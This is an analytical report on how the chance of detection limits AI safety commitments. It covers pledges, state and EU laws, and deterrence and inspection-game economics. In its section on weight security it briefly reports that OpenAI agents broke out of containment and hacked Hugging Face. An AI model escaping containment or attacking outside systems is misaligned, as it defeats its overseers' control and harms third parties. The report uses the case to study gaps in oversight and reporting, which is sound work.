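# How the chance of detection limits AI safety commitments

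## What have AI developers promised, and which promises can be enforced only after they are broken?

AI safety commitments are developers' promises about how they will train, test, guard and release advanced AI models. Some are voluntary, while others have the force of law in California and the European Union, and will in New York from January 2027. They apply mainly to the largest general-purpose models, known as frontier models, and to a few severe dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and systems that escape their developer's control.

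Few of these promises come with a physical or legal barrier that stops a developer from breaking them. A developer that has promised to hold back a dangerous model can still release it, and a regulator can respond only if it learns of the release and can prove that the developer broke a promise. How much the promise restrains the developer therefore depends partly on the chance that someone detects the breach.

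### The voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024

The first broad set of promises dates from July 2023. Seven companies signed it at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). Eight more joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

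*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House text the companies signed, contains eight commitments. The companies agreed to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to publish a report on safety tests with each significant new public release. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone who holds them run the model. This last promise is fairly concrete, since it calls for limiting access to staff whose jobs require it and running a programme to detect insider threats.

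Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only models more powerful than any on the market at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The promise to report covers only public releases, so a company need not report on a model it uses only in-house (internal deployment). The commitments do not address pausing or the size of training runs. They name nobody to check compliance and set no penalty for breaking them. The companies meant them to last only until regulation on the same issues came into force.

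Sixteen organisations went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each of them to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks are intolerable, and to publish a policy for staying below them by the next summit, in France. Each organisation also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing could bring the risks below the threshold. The widely shared form of the pause commitment originated in this promise. The UK government's web page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) records that more organisations had signed by February 2025.

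The Seoul text gives its signatories considerable discretion. Their approaches "may evolve" if they explain the changes publicly. They may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks. The text requires that it be possible to assess whether a threshold has been crossed, but does not specify who should make that assessment.

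The policies that followed, called safety frameworks, set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy, Google its Frontier Safety Framework and xAI its Risk Management Framework. Some thresholds are numerical. For example, xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lies more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to a count cited in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on tracking by the watchdog The Midas Project. Developers publish test results alongside a model in a second kind of document, the system card (or model card).

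Under these commitments, the developer writes the standard, runs the tests and judges the outcome. It can also change the standard, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause.

### What the law has made binding

Among the US states, California acted first. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. The text, in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which duties apply. The line is 10^26 arithmetic operations. (One such operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP, and the total used in training is the usual measure of a run's size.) Any company that trains a model above the line, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". If its revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous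 year, it is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it;
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with reasons;
- publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk tests and their results no later than the moment it releases a new model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, normally every three months.

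Every frontier developer, large or not, must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

The statute provides for no routine inspections and requires no independent audit, though the Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports that developers send in. It relies more on employees who manage the risk of critical incidents. They may report a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior, and the company may not retaliate. Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation and applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller firm that trained a frontier model and then hid an incident would be breaking the law but would not face that penalty.

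The California Legislature had considered a stronger version of the bill. Its bill analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and took risk assessments of internal models out of public view. The last two changes make violations less likely to be detected.

New York's RAISE Act repeats much of the Californian text, including the thresholds for computation and revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The Attorney General may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These maximums also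 fell before the final version, from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Two bodies will check compliance with New York's RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). An AI oversight office in the Department of Financial Services handles registration and incident reports, and a new unit under the Attorney General pursues violations. The oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and the Attorney General's unit was still recruiting in mid-November.

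The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must test these models, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do so. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. The European Commission checks compliance through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines. Under Article 101 of the Act, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred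 times the Californian maximum for a single violation.

Illinois has since added outside checking through a frontier AI law, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law requires independent auditors to examine developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026) and starts to apply in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). California passed two auditing laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, in autumn 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes them as a state-recognised framework that includes independent verification organisations.

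California and New York require a company to follow the framework it wrote, so how much these laws bind the company depends on what it puts in that framework. Gallagher argues that this rewards vague drafting. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. The compliance framework has risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. If only that framework counts under the law, breaching the detailed policy is not in itself a violation. A false public statement about the detailed policy might still be a violation, because SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

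Others defend the design. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, in *Trust but Verify* (2026), describe SB 53 as a bargain: companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies get the power to verify it. Public verification is still being developed, and the same report calls on California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

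### Enforcement after the fact, and the alternatives

Nearly all the duties above, like speed limits, are enforced only after they are broken. Other arrangements act before a breach.

Medicines usually need approval before release. The maker has to give a regulator satisfactory evidence before selling anything, so the regulator doesn't need to discover a failure to test. Hardware limits would build the restriction into the chips or data centres, for instance with chips that don't work in very large clusters without a licence code. Resident inspectors are stationed at the site, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's are at power plants, and can see a violation as it begins. All three still depend on detection, because a developer could train at an undeclared site or tamper with the chips. But these acts are often larger and harder to hide than the ones that would otherwise have to be detected.

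New York comes closest to requiring a licence. From January 2027 no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, but nothing about the model's safety. The State of New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file and requires the office to publish a list of the developers that have filed, so anyone can see who is missing. In Europe the Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but this power too applies only once the model is on the market. Proposals that would apply earlier, such as the AI "speed limits" in a bill reported in CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026), are not yet law.

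### Four commitments compared

How well a promise can be enforced after it is broken depends heavily on what kind of act breaks it. The table compares four commitments, with entries based on how each act works. The timings are rough.

| Commitment | What breaks it | Who could see it | How soon | Can the damage be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare training above a compute threshold | Training past the line and not declaring it | Staff, the data-centre operator | During the run for insiders; at release, if ever, for others | Partly: oversight can start late, but the model exists |
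| Pause when risks are too high | Releasing the model | Anyone | The same day | Partly: a company can shut down an online service but cannot recall published weights |
| | Continuing to train it or use it internally | Staff | Months, or never | Partly: a company can delete the model but keeps what it learned |
| Protect model weights | Weak security, or a theft that it allows | Security staff, the thief | Days to never | No: nobody can recall a copy |
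| Publish test results | Releasing a model with no report | Anyone | The same day | Mostly: the company can publish late |
| | Publishing a misleading report | Staff, outside testers | Months, or never | Partly: people have relied on it in the meantime |

**Compute thresholds.** The developer knows how much computation it has used, but outsiders have to estimate it. Under SB 53, fine-tuning and other later training count towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a model can cross it without any single training run that large. The European Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's threshold, or of learning that it will. SB 53 has no such requirement, and a developer's first public duty under it may come only when it releases the model. The Californian legislature instructed the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every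 year, starting by January 2027, and to aim for ones that parties other than the developer can verify.

**Pauses.** A developer judges for itself whether its model's risk has reached the threshold for a pause. If it concludes that the risk is just below the threshold, its promise to pause doesn't apply, and an outsider who disagrees needs the test data to show that the developer is wrong. None of the three laws sets a danger level at which training must stop. California and New York require a developer to follow its own framework, so if the framework has no pause clause, continuing to train doesn't breach either state's law.

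**Weight security.** A company may break its promise to secure its model weights by neglecting its defences for a year and still lose nothing, and only its security staff would know. If a thief copies the weights, the company still has its own copy and may not notice the theft. The legal duty to report incidents does little to expose this, because SB 53 counts theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the RAISE Act uses the same words. SB 53's whistleblower section has a wider definition that includes loss of property, but this only determines which employees the law protects and doesn't change what the company must report. The bar for loss of control is just as high. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a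 site that hosts AI models, the state's position was that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

**Publication of test results.** Outsiders can easily see when a developer fails to publish a document on time. xAI, for example, published its full framework six months after the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. But a reader of a system card cannot tell whether the developer ran other tests and left them out, and both American laws allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The laws do require the developer to keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could still examine it later.

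### From breach to sanction

Being seen is only the start. Before a breach costs the developer anything, someone must notice the act, trace it to the party responsible, and prove that it broke the commitment. Then a sanction has to follow, meaning any cost imposed for the breach, such as a fine, an injunction or lost business. The chance of getting through all four steps is a product:

P(sanction) = P(noticed) × P(traced, if noticed) × P(proved, if traced) × P(sanctioned, if proved)

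If each of the four steps succeeds 70% of the time, the chance of a sanction is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24, so a developer that breaks its promise escapes in about three cases out of four, although no single step looks weak. The first three steps together succeed 34% of the time. This is the detection probability, which this report defines as the chance that a breach is noticed, traced and proved well enough to sanction. The multiplication holds even if the steps influence one another, because each rate is measured only among cases that passed the earlier steps. Making one step perfect would raise the chance of a sanction only to 34%. For an even chance, all four steps would have to succeed about 84% of the time.

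The laws affect each step differently. A breach is more likely to be noticed when more people can see it. If three people each have a 30% chance of spotting a breach, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 66%. Protection for employees therefore matters, and removing contractors from it was a real loss. Tracing is easy for a public document but hard for stolen weights, where an investigator may have to identify both the thief and the lapse that let the thief in. A breach is harder to prove when a framework is loosely worded; OpenAI defended one disputed release by calling its own framework "ambiguous". SB 53 and the RAISE Act also exempt a developer's false statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. In both states, the Attorney General decides whether to sue for a civil penalty, and the RAISE Act gives private parties no right to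 sue over violations.

Late discovery is a further obstacle. The reporting deadlines of 15 days and 72 hours start when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. They do not limit the detection lag, which is the time between a breach and its discovery.

Two breaches can carry a similar risk of punishment for different reasons, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a developer releases a model with no safety report, everyone notices and knows who did it. If proof then succeeds nine times in ten, but the Attorney General sues in only one proven case in ten, the chance of a sanction is 9%. If outsiders notice a hidden training run one time in five, and identifying the developer, proving the breach and suing each succeed nine times in ten, the chance is about 15%. More inspectors would help detect the hidden run but would do almost nothing about the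 missing report, where the weak step is the decision to sue.

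## How does the chance of being caught determine what a penalty is worth?

Whether a one-in-ten chance of a sanction restrains a developer depends on how large the sanction is and how much the breach would earn. Economists worked out how these quantities relate for ordinary crime and tax evasion. The same arithmetic applies to companies and, with more difficulty, to states.

### The deterrence condition

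The modern theory begins with Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*. Becker, then an economist at Columbia University, assumed that people break a law when they expect to do better by breaking it than by using their time and resources in some other way. On this account, offenders can have the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

In Becker's model an offence brings an income Y. With probability p the offender is convicted and suffers a punishment worth f in money. If U is the satisfaction (utility) that the offender gets from a given income, the expected utility of the offence is

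EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For an offender who cares only about the average outcome, this comes down to an expected income of Y − pf. Now let g be a developer's gain from breaking a promise, compared with keeping it, and let S be the sanction. The breach pays on average if g is larger than p × S, so the threat deters it when

p × S > g

This is the deterrence condition. Dividing both sides by S gives a critical probability, g/S, which the chance of detection has to exceed.

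In this condition, p is the detection probability and S is the average sanction that follows proof. If an attorney general sues in only one proven case out of ten, a $1 million fine counts as $100,000 in S. The gain can be extra revenue or a saving, such as the money a company saves by skipping a month of safety tests or putting off an expensive security upgrade.

In an invented example, a developer has promised to finish certain tests before it releases a model. Skipping them would let it release a month early and earn an extra $50 million. With a fine of $1 million, the critical probability is 50/1, or 5,000%. No probability can exceed 100%, so the fine cannot deter the breach even if detection is certain. California caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove more than fifty separate violations from this one release for the fines to exceed the gain.

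A sanction of $1 billion lowers the critical probability to 50/1,000, or 5%, and any higher chance of detection is enough. If the breach has to pass through the four steps from notice to sanction, each step needs to succeed only about 47% of the time to give 5% overall, so even quite poor detection is enough when the sanction is this large. Better detection achieves nothing by itself if the sanction is small.

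### The case for rare detection and high fines

Becker concluded that the state can save money by lowering the chance of conviction and raising the fine. If it halves the chance and doubles the fine, p × S stays the same, and so does the deterrent effect on an offender who is indifferent to risk. The state spends less on investigators, prosecutors and courts, while the larger fine only transfers money. In the example, a 5% chance of a $1 billion fine and a 1% chance of a $5 billion fine both have an expected cost of $50 million, but the second needs far less investigation. By this reasoning, the best policy is an enormous fine with a chance of conviction close to zero.

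Becker thought the argument had limits, because it depends on how offenders regard risk. A rare, ruinous fine works especially well on people who dislike risk, since they fear it more than a frequent, moderate fine with the same average. Offenders who like risk respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size. Becker cited estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the size of the punishment, which in this model means that the offenders liked risk. He also observed that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe.

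A developer that has staked its survival on being first may be more willing to take risks than a cautious firm. If so, a very small chance of a huge fine would deter it less than the expected cost of the fine suggests.

California's AI law has the light inspection that Becker's argument recommends, but small fines. The argument works only when the fines are large.

### Why fines cannot rise without limit

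*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) surveys the work that followed Becker's article. In its basic model, the right fine is the harm divided by the chance of detection, h/p. An offender then faces an expected fine equal to the harm, and goes ahead only if the gain exceeds the harm. If a breach does $10 billion of damage and the authorities prove one breach in twenty, the formula gives a fine of $200 billion.

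Few companies could pay a fine that large. An offender can't pay more than it has, so threatening a fine above that amount adds no deterrence. For a young AI company with large debts, that limit may be well below the harm its model could cause. A company close to failure has even less to lose.

An authority can get around the ceiling by punishing the dangerous act instead of the disaster. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of harm. A $10 million fine after a rupture deters the owner from using the tank only if the owner can pay it. A $1 million fine for using the tank, whether or not it ruptures, has the same expected cost when liability is certain, and more owners can afford it. By the same reasoning, an authority could punish a company for skipping a safety test even though no company could pay for the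 catastrophe that the test might have averted. But the authority would have to detect the missing test, which is usually harder to notice than a catastrophe.

Another reason to stop short of the maximum fine is that some offenders dislike risk. The risk of an extreme fine is a heavy burden on them, and a smaller threat would deter them anyway. Polinsky and Shavell make this argument about individuals. It applies less clearly to a large company, whose shareholders may own many other stocks and can absorb a loss in one of them, though its managers may still fear losing their jobs over a fine.

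Courts also make mistakes, and mistakes in either direction weaken deterrence. Suppose that the authorities investigate a developer with probability a, that a guilty developer then escapes with probability εA, and that an innocent one is punished by mistake with probability εC. The extra sanction that a developer can expect from breaking its promise is

(1 − εA − εC) × a × S

Court errors weaken deterrence, because wrongful acquittals reduce the expected penalty for a breach and wrongful convictions give developers less reason to comply if they may be punished anyway. Suppose the authorities investigate one developer in ten, and courts acquit a fifth of the guilty and convict a tenth of the innocent among those investigated. With a $1 billion sanction, a breach then raises a developer's expected penalty by $70 million, compared with $100 million if courts made no errors. A vaguely worded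 safety framework makes both errors more likely, because neither the company nor the court can be sure what it required.

High sanctions can also reduce the chance of detection, as Polinsky and Shavell note, by giving offenders more reason to hide what they do. If a developer could cut its chance of detection from 10% to 4%, concealment would be worth up to $60 million under a $1 billion sanction, but only $60,000 under a $1 million fine. An authority that raises the fine may therefore have to spend more on detection to keep that chance from falling.

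Finally, the penalty should rise with the harm. Otherwise a company that has already decided to break a promise has no reason to choose a less dangerous way to break it. Polinsky and Shavell call this marginal deterrence. It requires smaller breaches to carry less than the maximum penalty, but a $1 million maximum leaves little room for smaller penalties that still deter when the gains run to tens of millions.

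In practice, corporate fines rarely come close to any of these limits. According to Polinsky and Shavell, fines for corporate breaches of health and safety rules are often tiny compared with the companies' assets. They cite an estimate that monetary sanctions on corporations average 33% of the harm, although this leaves out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits. They conclude that governments could raise fines considerably in many fields before offenders' wealth became the obstacle.

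### When detection comes late

So far p has had no date attached. A breach that stays hidden this year may come to light next year or the year after. If a breach that is still hidden has a chance d of discovery in each year, the chance of discovery within t years is

P(t) = 1 − (1 − d)^t

If the yearly chance of discovery is 15%, the chance of discovery within five years is P(5) = 1 − 0.85^5, or 56%. Within one month (t = 1/12), it is about 1.3%. Half of all such breaches would still be hidden after a little more than four years. The formula assumes that discovery is equally likely at any time, but real discoveries probably cluster around events such as a model's release, a lawsuit or an employee's departure.

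A large sanction can still deter a company despite a long delay before detection, if the company expects to be there to pay it. A company that will still be solvent in five years has to take into account the full 56% chance of being caught. Later payments count for less, but the effect is moderate. If the company discounts future costs at 10% a year, a $1 billion sanction that could come at any time in the next five years has an expected cost of about $460 million today, which is still nine times the $50 million gain from the early release.

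The result is different if, after a month, the advantage can no longer be reversed and the company can no longer be punished. Then only the 1.3% chance of detection in the first month matters. The $1 billion sanction has an expected cost of about $13 million, which is too little to deter the breach, and an adequate sanction would have to exceed $3.7 billion. The authorities could instead improve detection, but they would need a 46% chance of detecting the breach within a year to have even a 5% chance of detecting it within a month.

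*Timely inspection and deterrence*, a 2001 paper, includes this problem in a model of inspections. It defines a critical time, within which inspectors must detect illegal activity for the agreement to meet its objectives. For the theft of model weights, which nobody can undo, the critical time might be hours. For a misleading safety report, it could be as long as people take to act on the report.

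Early detection can also deprive the offender of the gain. If a regulator finds out in time to stop the early release, the developer pays S and earns nothing. The breach is then profitable only when (1 − p) × g is larger than p × S, so the critical probability falls from g/S to g/(g + S). The table gives both figures for the $50 million example.

| Sanction | Detection needed if the developer keeps the gain | Detection needed if detection cancels the gain |
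|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No probability is enough | 98% |
| $50 million | No probability is enough | 50% |
| $100 million | 50% | 33% |
| $1 billion | 5% | 4.8% |

Catching a breach in time to cancel the gain matters most when fines are low. A $1 million fine is useless if the breach is caught only after the event, but it could deter if the authorities can catch 98% of breaches in time to cancel the gain. That rate is very demanding, but it is at least below 100%. With a $1 billion sanction, cancelling the gain hardly changes the required detection rate.

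### When the gain puts the offender beyond punishment

Some breaches might both benefit the violator and protect it from punishment. A state that secretly built a much more capable AI system might gain a military lead that made retaliation too dangerous. A company might become so important to its government's defence or economy that no official would shut it down.

Suppose that there is a probability q that the breach succeeds so well that nobody can punish the offender afterwards. A sanction can then take effect only in the remaining cases, and the deterrence condition becomes

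p × (1 − q) × S > g

If q is 90%, the sanction has to be ten times as large as before to have the same effect. If q is 100%, the left side is zero, and no sanction can deter the breach. Better detection doesn't help either if it comes only after the offender is out of reach.

This calculation depends on the offender's own expectation. A government that wrongly believes it is about to gain a decisive lead will discount the threat of sanctions as much as one that is right.

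Even a likely fine may not deter a company that is close to bankruptcy. If its managers expect it to go bankrupt unless they release first, a later fine threatens money that they don't expect to have, so they may accept a large chance of a fine the company could never pay.

A threat works against a party with such expectations only if it can take effect before the party gains from the breach. Either someone who can still act must detect the breach within the critical time, or a barrier such as a licence must prevent it.

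### When the inspector responds

In Becker's model, the state chooses the chance of detection. But inspectors also react to what they expect to find. If every company seems to be following the rules, inspection looks like a waste of money. Game theorists study this as the inspection game, which they have applied to arms control, tax audits, fare evasion and pollution.

In a simple version, a firm decides whether to keep its promise, and an inspector decides whether to inspect. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. An inspection costs c. A breach that nobody inspects earns the firm g and does harm L, which the inspector counts as a loss. Inspecting a breach stops it, cancels the firm's gain and leads to the sanction S.

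| | Firm keeps its promise | Firm breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | Firm 0, inspector −c | Firm −S, inspector −c |
| Inspector stays away | Firm 0, inspector 0 | Firm +g, inspector −L |

If an inspection costs less than the harm it prevents, the inspector and the firm can't both settle on a single choice. If the inspector always inspects, the firm complies, and there is no point in inspecting. Once the inspector stops, the firm does better by breaking its promise, which makes inspecting worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, each side chooses at random, with fixed probabilities.

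Let x be the probability of inspection. The firm is indifferent between its two choices when the gain it expects from escaping equals the sanction it expects from an inspection:

(1 − x) × g = x × S, so x = g/(g + S)

Let y be the probability of a breach. The inspector is indifferent when the cost of inspecting equals the harm to be expected from staying away:

c = y × L, so y = c/L

In equilibrium, the size of the sanction does not affect how often the firm breaks its promise. If an inspection costs $2 million and an uninspected breach does $100 million of harm, the breach rate is 2%. For a firm that would gain $50 million from a breach, raising the sanction from $1 million to $1 billion cuts the equilibrium inspection rate from 98% to under 5% but leaves the breach rate at 2%. The harsher penalty deters breaches at first, but inspectors then find fewer and inspect less often, until breaking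 the promise is as attractive as it was before.

George Tsebelis, a political scientist, drew attention to this result in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989). He compared a driver deciding whether to speed with a person who has no umbrella and is deciding whether to stay at home when rain is likely. The person's decision doesn't affect the chance of rain, but the police adjust their patrols to how drivers behave. Tsebelis called the mistake of treating a thinking opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Tsebelis (1990) extended the argument and concluded that, under a wide variety of conditions, more severe penalties have no effect on crime at equilibrium.

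Later work has narrowed that claim. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) found that it holds only in some cases. Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, used a tax game in which the inspecting authority also receives the fine. A higher penalty makes each successful audit more rewarding, so the equilibrium rate of evasion falls. If the inspector in the example valued the fine like any other income, the breach rate would be c/(L + S). With a $1 billion sanction, that is about 0.2%, a tenth of the earlier figure.

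Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, let offenders choose among several levels of spending on compliance. Small changes in fines did not affect how often offenders chose each level, as Tsebelis had argued, but large changes could move them to a different level. In the model, if an inspection costs the agency more than it gains from catching even the worst offender, the agency never inspects and nobody complies, whatever the fine. A regulator with a tiny staff and many other duties could be in that position.

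The most important objection to Tsebelis came from the economists Hirshleifer and Rasmusen. As Franckx recounts, they replied that police can announce a policy and stick to it, even when it no longer looks worthwhile from day to day. Penalties then matter again, because they determine how much the inspector must spend to prevent breaches. If the inspector commits to a rate slightly above g/(g + S), the firm does best by always complying. For a $50 million gain and a $1 billion sanction, that means inspecting a little under 5% of the time, at an average cost of roughly $95,000. With a $1 million sanction, the rate has to exceed 98%, and the average cost is close to $2 million.

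Without commitment, the inspector in this example loses $2 million on average, whether by inspecting or by suffering the harm. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved more generally that a player who can commit to a set of probabilities in advance does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game without commitment.

A promise to inspect at a set rate is hard to keep once it has deterred breaches, because an authority that finds none for several years will come under pressure to cut its inspection budget. A statute can help by fixing the rate. Illinois, for example, requires an independent audit of frontier developers every year. California and New York let their attorneys general decide case by case whether to sue, so developers have no fixed rate to rely on.

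Commitment is harder when inspections are few and visible. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) studied an inspector who can visit a firm in only a limited number of periods. The firm sees each visit, so it knows when the inspector has none left. It also keeps what it gained from earlier undetected violations, even if the inspector catches it later.

Suppose an inspector has one visit a year, and a violation takes a month, gains the firm $50 million and carries a $1 billion penalty if caught. In equilibrium, the inspector uses the visit in the first month with a probability of 1 in 32, and a firm planning one violation can expect to make 11/32 of the gain, or about $17 million. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector can commit to the same random schedule in advance, the firm obeys the law as long as any visits remain. After the last visit, the firm can break the law without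 being caught until the next year. An authority therefore benefits from keeping a visit in reserve or hiding how many it has left.

### Cheats who mind being caught

Cryptographers reached a similar idea while working on a different problem. In secure multiparty computation, parties who distrust one another compute a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their private data. Designers used to assume either that the parties would follow the instructions while trying to learn what they could about one another's data, or that they might cheat in any way. Protocols could protect against unrestricted cheating, but they were often too slow to use.

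*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2009) introduced the covert adversary, a party that is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught, and weighs that risk against the benefit. Aumann and Lindell had in mind companies and governments that could not risk the embarrassment of exposure. A protocol for such parties must guarantee that the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor, ε. It does not have to make cheating impossible. If ε times the loss from exposure is greater than the gain from cheating, the adversary is better off not cheating.

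In one of their protocols, a party prepares several scrambled copies of a computation and sends them to the other party, which opens all but one at random to check that they are correct. Both then use the unopened copy. A party that corrupts one copy out of ten escapes only if that copy stays closed, a chance of one in ten. Together with a second safeguard, ten copies give a deterrence factor of about 90%, and three give 50%. At 50%, the protocol is only a constant factor slower than a classic one that assumes both parties follow the rules.

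Aumann and Lindell also distinguish protocols by whether a cheating party keeps its gain after being caught. In the weaker version, the cheating party learns the others' secrets even if they catch it, while in the stronger version it learns nothing if caught. They compare the weaker version to a law that lets captured bank robbers keep the money. The two columns of the table above differ in the same way, because early detection cancels the developer's gain.

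In the basic model, an honest party that detects cheating cannot prove it to anyone else, as *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) explains. Asharov and Orlandi addressed this in 2012 by enabling the honest party to produce evidence that any third party can check. Such evidence could matter a great deal in an agreement between states, since allies and international bodies may want proof before they join in sanctions.

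Designers of systems that let rival states check each other's AI compute have adopted the covert adversary model. In one kind of proposal, devices on a data centre's network cables record the traffic and give the inspecting state only a cryptographic fingerprint of each record. That state later picks fingerprints at random, and the operator must produce the matching records inside a sealed computing environment, where software checks whether the work was allowed. This lets the inspecting state check for violations without seeing the operator's secrets or examining every task.

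Random checks are effective against large projects because a training run consists of many tasks, any of which could be checked. If inspectors check 1% of tasks and recognise every forbidden one they check, an operator that hides 100 forbidden tasks has a 63% chance of being caught. With 300 forbidden tasks, the chance is 95%. Either risk might be enough to deter a state that would suffer badly from exposure.

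These figures assume that a failed check proves cheating, but a record may also fail to match because of a hardware fault or an error in the checking software. If inspectors routinely accept such explanations, a cheat can use them too, but if they treat every mismatch as a violation, false alarms could destroy the agreement. The two governments would need to measure the normal rate of errors beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch. A cheat could also practise in secret on copies of the equipment and then try only the methods that had worked there.

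Sampling covers only the data centres in the system. A site that the operator has never declared has no recording devices and no fingerprints to sample, so no number of random checks at other sites can detect a forbidden training run there.

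## How often are companies in other industries caught?

The deterrence condition gives equal weight to the chance of detection and the size of the sanction, but offenders seem to respond to the two differently. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of studies of ordinary crime and concluded that a higher chance of being caught deters crime more reliably than a harsher punishment.

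### What the evidence on street crime covers

Several studies test whether harsher sentences deter crime by comparing people who face different sentences for similar acts. In Florida, penalties rise sharply at an offender's 18th birthday, when adult courts take over, but researchers found no significant drop in offending at that age. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect either. But under California's "three strikes" law, which threatens 25 years or more in prison, arrest rates were about 20% lower among people with two strikes than among similar offenders with one.

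Researchers study how the chance of being caught affects crime by looking for changes in policing that are unrelated to the crime rate. During terror alerts in Washington, D.C., in 2002 and 2003, police presence rose by perhaps half, and crime around the National Mall fell. In a randomised experiment, doubling patrols at high-crime spots cut calls about crime by 6% to 13%.

This evidence supports after-the-fact enforcement less than it may seem to, because Nagin attributes most of the effect to police whose visible presence stops crimes before they start. There is little strong evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others, and better investigations probably do little to raise the risk of arrest. A regulator that learns of a broken AI promise months later is more like a detective investigating a past crime than a patrol officer preventing one.

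Findings about street crime may not carry over to companies. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud changed less. Corporate offences seldom happen where a patrol could see them. Corporate penalties also start from a different level. The evidence that harsher penalties do little to deter crime mostly concerns prison sentences that were already long, where extra years add little. Short sentences can have a strong effect. In one experiment, the threat of a short jail term persuaded people to pay overdue fines. If a company's fine is tiny compared with its gain, raising it could still be a strong deterrent.

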